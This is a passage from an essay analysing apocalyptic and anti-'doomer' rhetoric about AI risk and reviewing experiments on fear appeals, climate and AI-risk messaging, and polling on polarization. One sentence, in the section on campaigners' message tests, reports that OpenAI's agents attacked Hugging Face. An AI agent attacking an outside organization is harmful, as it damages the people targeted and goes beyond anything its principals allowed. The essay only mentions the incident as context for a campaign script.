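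Some of this is an ordinary argument about national security, since an authoritarian government with much better AI than its rivals could do great harm. It becomes apocalyptic when people treat any delay as defeat. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and pause for three. If Chinese companies carry on at the same pace, the lead shrinks to nine months, and if they pause too, it stays at 12. The pause may still be a bad idea, but anyone who says it hands victory to China has to show that the lead is very short or that a slightly smaller one would be useless.

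Most of the manifesto is optimistic. Andreessen hopes for almost unlimited clean energy, very cheap goods and a population of 50 billion or more, and says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". But he also believes that societies "grow or die", and that a failure to grow leads to collapse. The ideas he blames include sustainability and social responsibility, so the ruin he describes sounds much broader than the effects of any one law.

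His best-known claim is that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Without the word "murder", this is a serious argument about the harm of delay. Suppose a one-year pause delays treatments that would have saved 500,000 people. If the pause also lowers by one in 10,000 the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, it saves 800,000 lives on average, more than are lost to the delay. If it lowers that chance by only one in 100,000, it saves 80,000, fewer than are lost. These figures are invented, but both sides need to make this comparison. Calling the delay murder counts the deaths it causes and ignores those it might prevent. A critic in Fortune (2023) made a similar point when he asked about the lives that AI might end.

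Sacks's remarks are much less apocalyptic than his use of the word "doomer" suggests. In August 2025 he argued that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models performed about equally well and none had raced ahead by improving itself. That is an empirical claim, and METR's later finding that AI was speeding up development at Anthropic counts somewhat against it. In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would suit it and hurt smaller companies. The accusation may be unfair, but the harm it describes is ordinary, not apocalyptic.

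Trump's statement isn't apocalyptic either. He asked for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and called it a matter of national security, but he didn't describe what would happen if America came second. A politician can refuse to slow AI down, or promise to win a race, without predicting that the country will otherwise fall.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel's lectures are apocalyptic in the older, religious sense. He calls himself a "small-o orthodox Christian" and bases his argument on the Bible. In Reason's summary, he cites a verse in Matthew to argue that the Antichrist will rise by talking about Armageddon "non-stop", and one in Thessalonians to argue that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety. In his account, frightened people will then accept a world government strong enough to protect them, and the Antichrist will take it over. Thiel gave the same explanation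 publicly in an interview for the Hoover Institution, where he suggested that nuclear weapons had made such a takeover possible. He said people weren't yet scared of apocalyptic weapons before 1945.

In the lectures, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He didn't say any particular person was the Antichrist, but he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires". According to Gizmodo, Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky. The description doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, since he wants governments to forbid only one dangerous line of research.

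The larger problem is that Thiel's sign of the Antichrist would appear whether or not a warning was true. If a real danger were too large for any one country to handle, an honest person would talk about it constantly and ask governments to cooperate. Listeners couldn't use Thiel's account to tell this person from a would-be tyrant, and the honest person would look more suspicious as the danger became more urgent. Thiel also spent more than seven hours warning about the end of the world. He could fairly reply that he wasn't asking for a world government, but in that case the proposal is what makes someone suspicious, and the talk of Armageddon adds very little.

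His fear of concentrated power doesn't depend on the Antichrist. A body that could inspect every data center might abuse its authority, and people who want one ought to explain who would restrain it.

It is less clear that the lectures are industrial apocalyptic, because Thiel mainly expects people to lose political freedom, not an industry. They come closest when he includes tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions in an "Antichrist-like system" and complains that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". In a later essay, he imagined the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who builds rules in the name of safety. A writer for Fortune (2026) observed that this description exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel. The resemblance gives readers a reason to be suspicious of his argument but doesn't refute it.

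Unlike the coal advertisers, Thiel doesn't put all the evil on one side. He thinks America is the natural candidate both for the Antichrist's state and for the *katechon*, a force in Paul's letters that holds the Antichrist back. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul never explains what this force is, so interpreters can decide for themselves. By O'Leary's standard, Thiel's apocalypse is comic because he tells his listeners that "there are choices we have to make", though he gives them few practical instructions.

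In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026) uses the same idea to criticize people who warn about AI. She describes AI safety as the work of a "savior micromanager" who announces a catastrophe and gains authority by holding it back. She grants that AI brings some real risks, such as a hack of the Pentagon. She criticizes other people's apocalypticism at length, but she also declares that the "ultimate apocalypse" threatening America is "the loss of the frontier", meaning the loss of freedom to experiment with new technology. Premature guardrails would cause this loss, she argues, and she urges readers to explore AI with the freest models they can get.

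This is a good example of what Peeples and colleagues complained about, except that Wakefield at least applies the word to her own fear too. Andreessen calls AI risk a "millenarian apocalypse cult" but doesn't describe his own warning that way when he writes, a few pages later, that China may displace the Western way of life.

The comparison with coal is imperfect because coal companies did not campaign to persuade the public that coal might kill everyone, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said this about AI. The AI industry therefore has no single position for critics to expose. Both sides can also claim to be outsiders. Andreessen writes as though engineers were struggling against a hostile elite, but Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that the Senate majority leader listened to him and that he had a place at the leader's next forum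 on AI. Amodei runs one of the most powerful AI companies, but has addressed the public as someone who can't stop the race alone.

### What the ridicule leaves out

Andreessen's passage on the "cult" is a parody. He copies a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and inserts references to AI in square brackets, so that the "dramatic events" believers expect become AI bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes. He also suggests that people who work on AI safety are "paid to be doomers". The Center for AI Safety's statement, published a week earlier, did not call for bans or airstrikes.

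The writer Alan Jacobs points out other omissions in his notes on Andreessen's essay. Andreessen uses Yudkowsky's proposals to make AI's critics look extreme, but doesn't mention that Yudkowsky is far from typical of them. He also questions other people's financial motives without mentioning that he stands to become much richer if AI succeeds. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he isn't defending his own side.

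He goes too far, though, in saying that Andreessen only called people names. Andreessen also argued that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is no more alive than a toaster. This is a poor argument, since a chess program isn't alive either and still makes the moves that lead to winning.

Ball's (2025) review in the Spectator, *The end is nigh*, is funnier and more mixed. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and terrible geopolitics. He says Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired both an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business and Ziz, the leader of a group that prosecutors and journalists have linked to several killings. He leaves out that Ziz had turned against Yudkowsky's circle years before. In 2019, police arrested Ziz at a protest against an organization closely connected to that circle.

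Ball also makes the serious objection that the book's military threats could start a nuclear war. But he makes the proposal easier to laugh at by saying the great powers would simply have to trust one another. The book's treaty relies on inspections, which countries usually ask for because they don't trust one another. Ball complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why safeguards would fail, but they devote a chapter to it, comparing the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A reviewer might find the comparisons weak, but Ball doesn't mention them.

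The review is only partly burlesque. Ball praises the book's explanation of how current models work and allows that this prediction of doom might be the correct one. Like Watkins in the New Statesman, he ridicules Yudkowsky without quite claiming that he is wrong.

### Do people who warn about AI do the same?

They sometimes do. Ball noticed that in the parables that open the book's chapters, skeptics "scoff at the wiser, alarmist character" and then die horribly. This is the simplest form of burlesque, because the author invents the opponent and can give him bad arguments. Real skeptics have better arguments. LeCun, for example, has technical reasons to doubt that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

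Not every parable works like this. In one, the Aztecs are confident as they await the Spanish because they have never heard of guns. Their confidence is mistaken but reasonable given what they know, and a reader can imagine making the same mistake, so the parable is closer to what Burke calls comedy than to burlesque.

Yudkowsky's answer to Thiel's charge of serving the Antichrist was more restrained than the charge itself. In a statement in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, he said he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief. He jokingly treated the charge as a question for the proper authorities and didn't offer a theory of Thiel's motives.

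Critics of AI enthusiasts can be rougher. Jacobs guesses that Andreessen has never read *Frankenstein* and accuses him of not caring about the people the atomic bombs killed. Andreessen had mocked Oppenheimer's guilt on the grounds that the bombs helped end one world war and prevent another. Jacobs could have disputed this but didn't. He does mark several of Andreessen's points as true, including some about jobs and living standards, so his piece is not purely a burlesque.

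## Do apocalyptic messages about AI persuade people?

Foust and Murphy argue that fatalistic warnings lead readers to give up. Their argument implies two predictions that an experiment could test. The resignation prediction is that a message presenting the end as fated makes people less willing to act, because they stop believing that anything they do will help. The remedy prediction is that the same threat makes people more willing to act when the message also describes a feasible remedy they could carry out together, such as a treaty.

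A researcher could test both predictions by writing three versions of an article about the danger of superintelligence that differ only in how they end. One says nobody can stop the companies, another says governments could still agree to a treaty that inspectors would enforce, and the third stops after describing the danger. The researcher would assign the versions at random and ask every reader to write to a politician. The resignation prediction fails if the hopeless ending produces as many letters as the version that stops after the danger. The remedy prediction fails if the treaty ending makes no difference, or if it reassures readers so much that they write fewer letters. Nobody seems to have published this exact experiment about AI, so the evidence has to come from studies that partly resemble it.

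Those studies also measure different responses. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone without worrying about it, worry without supporting any particular law, or support a law without doing anything to get it passed. Asking people for their opinions is much cheaper than watching what they do, so researchers know far more about belief, worry and policy support than about action.

### Threat and efficacy

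The psychological counterpart of Foust and Murphy's argument is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. Researchers have used it mostly to study health campaigns. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that Witte thought people first judge a threat by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. Otherwise they judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action works and whether they could take it.

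People who feel threatened try to control the danger if they feel capable of it, but if they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever brought it up. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes this choice between danger control and fear control as the model's core assumption.

Suppose a family reads in a leaflet that radon, a radioactive gas, may be collecting in their cellar and could give them lung cancer. If the leaflet comes with a cheap test kit and the price of a fan that removes the gas, they will probably test for it. If they read only that the gas is there and nobody can get rid of it, they may decide the leaflet is a scam, even though the gas is just as dangerous.

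The comparison with AI is imperfect because a family can install a fan by itself, but a treaty requires governments to act. To feel able to do something about superintelligence, readers have to believe that a ban would work, that governments might agree to one, and that a letter or a vote would make some difference. An article that recommends a sensible policy can therefore still leave its readers feeling helpless.

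Frightening messages persuade people better than many of their critics suggest. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On attitudes, intentions and behavior combined, people who received a more frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction it recommended than the comparison group did (d = 0.29). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average recipient of the more frightening message scored further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

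The effect was larger when the message included a statement about efficacy, which supports the remedy prediction. But Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This counts against a strong version of the resignation prediction, in which people who hear of a threat without a remedy do less than if nobody had warned them. The finding is weaker evidence about fatalistic messages, because health campaigners rarely tell the public that nothing can be done, and saying so may have a different effect from not mentioning a remedy.

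Some individual studies have found the opposite. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, intended to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. It also notes that fear appeals seem to work better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for repeated ones. Political campaigning mostly requires repeated action.

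The evidence is thinnest on behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most published since 2020, and finds that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the 54 measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a frightening appeal, and found no detectable difference in the proportion who got the vaccine. Some psychologists doubt that fear directly causes behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* quotes Schwarz and Clore's remark that fear doesn't predict "whether people will sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running".

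Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors them, while Kok and colleagues think they work only in very rare cases. The average result is at least a reason to doubt that frightening people is usually a mistake.

### Two tests of climate messages

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI catastrophe than tetanus is, because no individual can prevent it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied warnings about climate change in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They started from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A warning that innocent people will suffer terribly contradicts this belief, and people can keep the belief by doubting the warning.

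The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a study whose first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates. The students answered questions about their politics, their doubts about global warming and how just they thought the world was, then read a news article about warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased skepticism about climate change and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern.

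In their second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's belief in justice instead of measuring it. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that they recruited 45 people online in 15 American cities and had them unscramble sentences. Half got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences about justice often failing. Everyone then watched alarming videos about global warming. The people given the sentences about justice prevailing came away more skeptical about warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

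These results fit both predictions fairly well, although the explanation differs from Witte's. For Feinberg and Willer, a solution helps because it makes the world seem fair again, even if the reader doesn't feel able to act. The samples were also very small. The second experiment had 45 people, 22 or 23 in each half, so a few unusual participants could have changed the result. In a 2021 replication study, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues noted that psychologists still disagreed about whether combining a dire message with a solution has this effect. On its own, the 2011 paper is too little evidence to support general advice about how to talk about catastrophe.

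*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger test. The team asked other researchers to propose ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, chose 11, and tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was "doom and gloom" messaging about the consequences of warming. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then completed the same four measures.

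| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Effect of the doom message | Largest effect of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, such as that climate change is a serious threat to humanity | No average decrease | 2.3%, from making climate change feel closer |
| Policy support | Nine statements, such as support for higher carbon taxes | No average decrease, but a decrease among people who began with low or moderate belief | 2.6%, from writing a letter to a future generation |
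| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about meat, dairy and emissions | 12.1% more sharing | 12.1%, from the doom message |
| Action | Pages completed of a tedious task, each of which paid for a real tree | Fewer trees | None did better than the control group |

Doom messages increased people's willingness to share a fact about climate change more than any other approach did, but they reduced tree planting. They increased sharing even among people who generally didn't believe in climate change, though they reduced support for climate policy among some of the same people. Sharing didn't seem to replace planting, since people who were willing to share the fact also planted more trees.

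The fall in tree planting looks like resignation, and Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness as a possible explanation, but the length of the survey may also explain it. The methods that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, and people who have spent several minutes on a survey may not want to spend more time picking out numbers on a screen. Writing to a future generation increased policy support more than any other method, yet it also reduced planting, and it hardly tells people that catastrophe is inevitable. When the researchers adjusted for the time each method took, some of the negative effects remained and five other methods increased planting.

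The study gives the remedy prediction some support. Examples of effective collective action increased support for climate policy among people who started with modest to high belief in climate change, but they did not lead people to plant more trees than the control group did. The type of remedy probably matters too. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of the same kind, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a practice that large environmental organizations promote, did not change their behavior.

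### What warnings about AI change

Some critics worry that stories about extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

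The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

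This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract readers from present harms. It can't show whether years of coverage would, or whether talk of extinction draws funding and officials' attention away from those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation. In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article focuses on distraction and reports effects on beliefs about AI, not on signatures.

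The closest thing to a direct test of the two predictions is Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarizes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* on the Effective Altruism Forum ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that future AI systems could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version began with fear and ended with hope.

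Which article worked best depended on what she measured. The fear article was the most effective at convincing people that the existential risk was high. Of those who read it, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences among the three articles could have been due to chance. The fear article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them.

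The result about the pause counts against the resignation prediction, since the article that offered no remedy increased support for the more drastic policy the most. However, that article didn't say that catastrophe was inevitable, and the survey question about a pause then gave readers a remedy. People who had just read something frightening may have welcomed the first solution they were offered, but an advocate can't count on someone else to offer one.

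The result about regulation gives the remedy prediction modest support. Johanna found that the hope article worked partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. She assigned the articles at random but couldn't do the same with beliefs about regulation, so people who already liked regulation may also have rated it as effective. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, pointed out that with only one article for each emotion, something else about the articles could explain the differences. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had only a summer to do the work.

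Soares has tested a much starker message, the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

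Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers changed their views most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

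The survey shows that a very stark warning need not put off a willing audience, but it shows little more, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and most already agreed with its conclusion. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour. Soares was also assessing his own talk. Kestin and Soares list many of these limitations.

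For the main question, people also had to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so a higher answer means that a person became more worried about what happens if nobody intervenes. It doesn't show whether they became more or less hopeful that somebody would intervene, so it doesn't test the resignation prediction. The survey also had no question about what people planned to do.

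### Tests by campaigners

Some of the most recent evidence comes from consultants and from organizations that want the public to act on AI. They have a practical reason to test messages, but they also have reasons to find that their preferred approach works, and their studies don't usually have to pass peer review.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that advocates should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. In the paper's October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first overall, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was worst or second worst for most groups,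 though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method measures which message people prefer, but a message can come last and still work. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, 10 would sign after reading about extinction, and 12 after reading about jobs. The extinction message would double the number of signatures but still rank below the jobs message. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no message, and they did not count signatures, phone calls or any other action. Their focus groups also give reason for caution about the winning message, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

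Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for the failure of existential risk is less well supported than the ranking. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but the survey didn't test any of these explanations. They admit that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move the public, and reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That reply is reasonable, but it undermines the idea that death is what puts people off. If people simply refused to think about dying, the film should have failed too.

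The need for something familiar also appeared in focus groups run by the consultancy Engagious in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk in what the firm calls dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it. The scripts started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to future catastrophe, and ended with specific government measures, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

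In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, the full story of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

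In O'Leary's terms, the firm replaced an appeal to authority with an event people could look up. The improvement is believable, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of that change. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and its summary doesn't give the number of participants. Both scripts ended with remedies, so the comparison can't show what effect the remedies had.

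In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, advocates may be able to win support for a safety law without convincing anybody that the world could end. It would be harder to win support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence this way, because such a ban makes little sense to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

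None of these tests shows that any message about AI gets people to do anything. The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, has tried to get closer to testing this. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's director sought money for experiments in Britain and the United States with eight conditions each. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested* reports that the lab ran a British trial with 3,467 people in March 2026, which measured willingness to act as well as concern. It summarizes the main finding as "salience ≠ mobilization", which presumably means that making people notice a danger is different from making them willing to act on it. This fits the climate results, but it is one line, without effect sizes, on the website of a group that drafts and tests campaign messages. Willingness to act is also self-reported.

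### Does doom advertise the technology?

The science writer Adam Becker thinks AI warnings persuade people in a way their authors don't intend, by advertising the companies that build AI. *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, a Religion News Service commentary by the religion scholar Russell Johnson, quotes his claim in The Atlantic that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. Both groups describe the technology as immensely powerful, which makes a company that seems to be building it attractive to investors.

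The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related accusation in their book *The AI Con*. They accept that some people who sign statements about AI risk are sincere, but say that others, including Musk and Altman, use the danger to exaggerate their systems' power and attract money. Bender and Hanna's claim is about motives and Becker's is about effects, so either could be true without the other. An executive who exaggerates a danger to impress investors might frighten them off instead, and a sincere critic might attract investors without meaning to.

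An experiment could test the effect on customers or investors by having some read that an AI system might kill everyone, others read an equally impressive account of its abilities without the danger, and the rest read nothing about it. No such experiment seems to exist, but if Becker is right, the people who read about the danger should be more willing to buy or invest than those who read nothing. If they were also more willing than those who read only about the abilities, that would show that the danger itself adds to the appeal. The warning would help the industry overall only if this gain outweighed any increase in support for restrictions.

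Some experiments are relevant to parts of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which is a small step in the direction Becker describes. But believing that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't obviously make people want to buy it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked one group how powerful they thought AI was, which is closer to Becker's point, but their main article doesn't report the answers. Johanna's readers became more supportive of regulation and, after the fear article, of a pause, which would make that article a poor advertisement for the AI industry, at least among the general public.

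Johnson's example is a Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant killing him in various ways. Amazon evidently thought the joke would not hurt sales. But the commercial makes fun of the fear, so if it worked, it may have done so by making the fear seem silly. Religion News Service gives no sales figures that would help determine whether it worked.

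Investment in AI grew enormously during the years when warnings of extinction became common. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for this growth than the warnings, which is that ChatGPT impressed people. Investment followed because the product was popular, and warnings followed because the technology was advancing quickly. Showing that the warnings caused the investment would require evidence that money arrived after particular warnings and would not have arrived otherwise.

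The claim is more plausible for AI developers than for their customers. Johnson mentions that Tim Berners-Lee said his work on the internet was inspired by an Arthur C. Clarke story in which a telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Altman similarly wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

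This is the best evidence I know of for a version of Becker's claim, although it is one executive's opinion of a man who was asking governments to stop companies like the executive's own. It also concerns years when few people took the idea of human-level AI seriously, and when Yudkowsky was known for his hopes about superhuman AI as well as his fears. A warning that draws attention to an obscure technology may do little to sell a famous one. Historians could learn more by asking the founders and early investors of AI companies what they had read, and whether AI's danger or its power attracted them.

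## Do apocalyptic warnings cause backlash and polarize the AI debate?

A warning can persuade most people who hear it and still turn the rest into determined opponents. Most experiments on AI messages measured what people thought just after reading an article or a few headlines, so they can't show what happens once opponents reply, politicians take sides and the argument goes on for years.

### How a warning could divide its audience

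Ideas from O'Leary and Burke suggest one way apocalyptic warnings could cause backlash, although neither was writing about AI and the application is open to dispute. If a speaker announces that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone soon, opponents can call the speaker another false prophet, because people have predicted the end many times and have always been wrong. Each year without a catastrophe then seems to prove the opponents right, even if the speaker never gave a date.

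Apocalyptic warnings make the audience choose between believing and denying them. A listener who thinks the chance of disaster is 3% and wants better safety tests has no obvious place in that argument. Believers find her complacent, deniers think she has fallen for a scare, and she has to move toward one side if she wants allies.

Each side also has to explain why the other won't listen. Believers can blame greedy companies, while deniers can blame a cult or a company trying to scare the government into crushing its competitors. People who think their opponents are wicked have little reason to keep reading what those opponents write.

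In 2020, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger already foresaw in their research agenda, ARCHES, that the subject of AI catastrophe might become politicized.

Opponents can call any warning a false prophecy, even a cautious one. A company that would lose money under a new law has a reason to ridicule the law's supporters, however they speak. A backlash that follows a stark warning might therefore have followed a mild one too, which weakens the prediction that apocalyptic warnings cause backlash.

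"Backlash" and "polarization" also cover several different things. Suppose a scientist says AI will destroy humanity, and a state legislature takes up a bill to test AI systems. A voter may decide the scientist is a crank and ignore him, which is individual rejection. AI companies may pay for advertisements against the bill, which is organized opposition. Democrats may come to support the bill while Republicans turn against it, which divides the parties in their opinions. Supporters and opponents may also start to despise each other, even if nobody's opinion of the bill changes. Somebody may set fire to a data center. Any of these could happen without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for all of them.

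The evidence on whether individuals reject apocalyptic warnings comes mainly from experiments that test how people respond to messages. Frightening articles about AI made readers more concerned on average, but a doom message about the climate reduced support for climate policy among people who already had doubts. Rejection therefore seems to occur in some groups but not to be the usual response.

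### Amodei's account of the backlash

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described a similar pattern in recent history. He used "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable, and more broadly for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. These voices sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In his view, it was already clear then that this would provoke a backlash and leave the issue "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

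He held enthusiasts to the same standard. A footnote calls prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

Amodei named none of these voices and offered no evidence that they caused the change. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's use of "doomerism" a slur, or at least an ad hominem attack. He complained that Amodei was blaming the people trying to prevent a catastrophe for causing the backlash by being too pessimistic or sounding like science fiction.

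Near the end of his essay, Amodei also gives a different explanation. He writes that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", so that even the simplest restrictions struggle to get through. American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's own proposals for limits on chip exports and fairly modest rules, even though these didn't sound religious or call for a worldwide halt. This suggests that money mattered more than tone, but policymakers tired of talk about doom might have dismissed the modest proposals along with the extreme ones.

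Careful language didn't protect Amodei from ridicule either. He opened his essay by warning against doomerism and admitting that he might be wrong. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* nevertheless treats it as "a masterpiece of the form". The critic objects that companies warn of catastrophe while competing to deploy the technology, and Amodei could answer that objection only by changing what his company does.

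In another footnote, Amodei says that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI. He calls this a backlash too, though much of the public turned against AI itself and not, as politicians did, against warnings about it. He says the public's reaction gives him hope that people can agree on how to address the risks.

### Which party worries more?

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked Americans whether they feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew surveyed 3,488 adults for the latest poll, from June 22 to 28, 2026, and 5,023 adults for the previous one, from June 9 to 15, 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025).

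Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) compares the parties, counting independents with the party they lean toward. The figures below are the percentages who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans 14 points higher |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans 14 points higher |
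| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans 13 points higher |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans 9 points higher |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats 1 point higher |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats 7 points higher |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT became famous, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that everyone would die, and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. Over the same period, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. If stark warnings were driving one party away, as the backlash prediction holds, the effect didn't appear in the year when people first heard so many of them.

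The parties moved closer together before they moved apart. When Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the issue had become polarized, the latest Pew survey found them one point apart, closer than in any earlier year. He may have meant politicians and commentators, whom Pew didn't survey. By June 2026 the gap had widened again, with the parties' positions reversed, but it was only half as large as in 2021.

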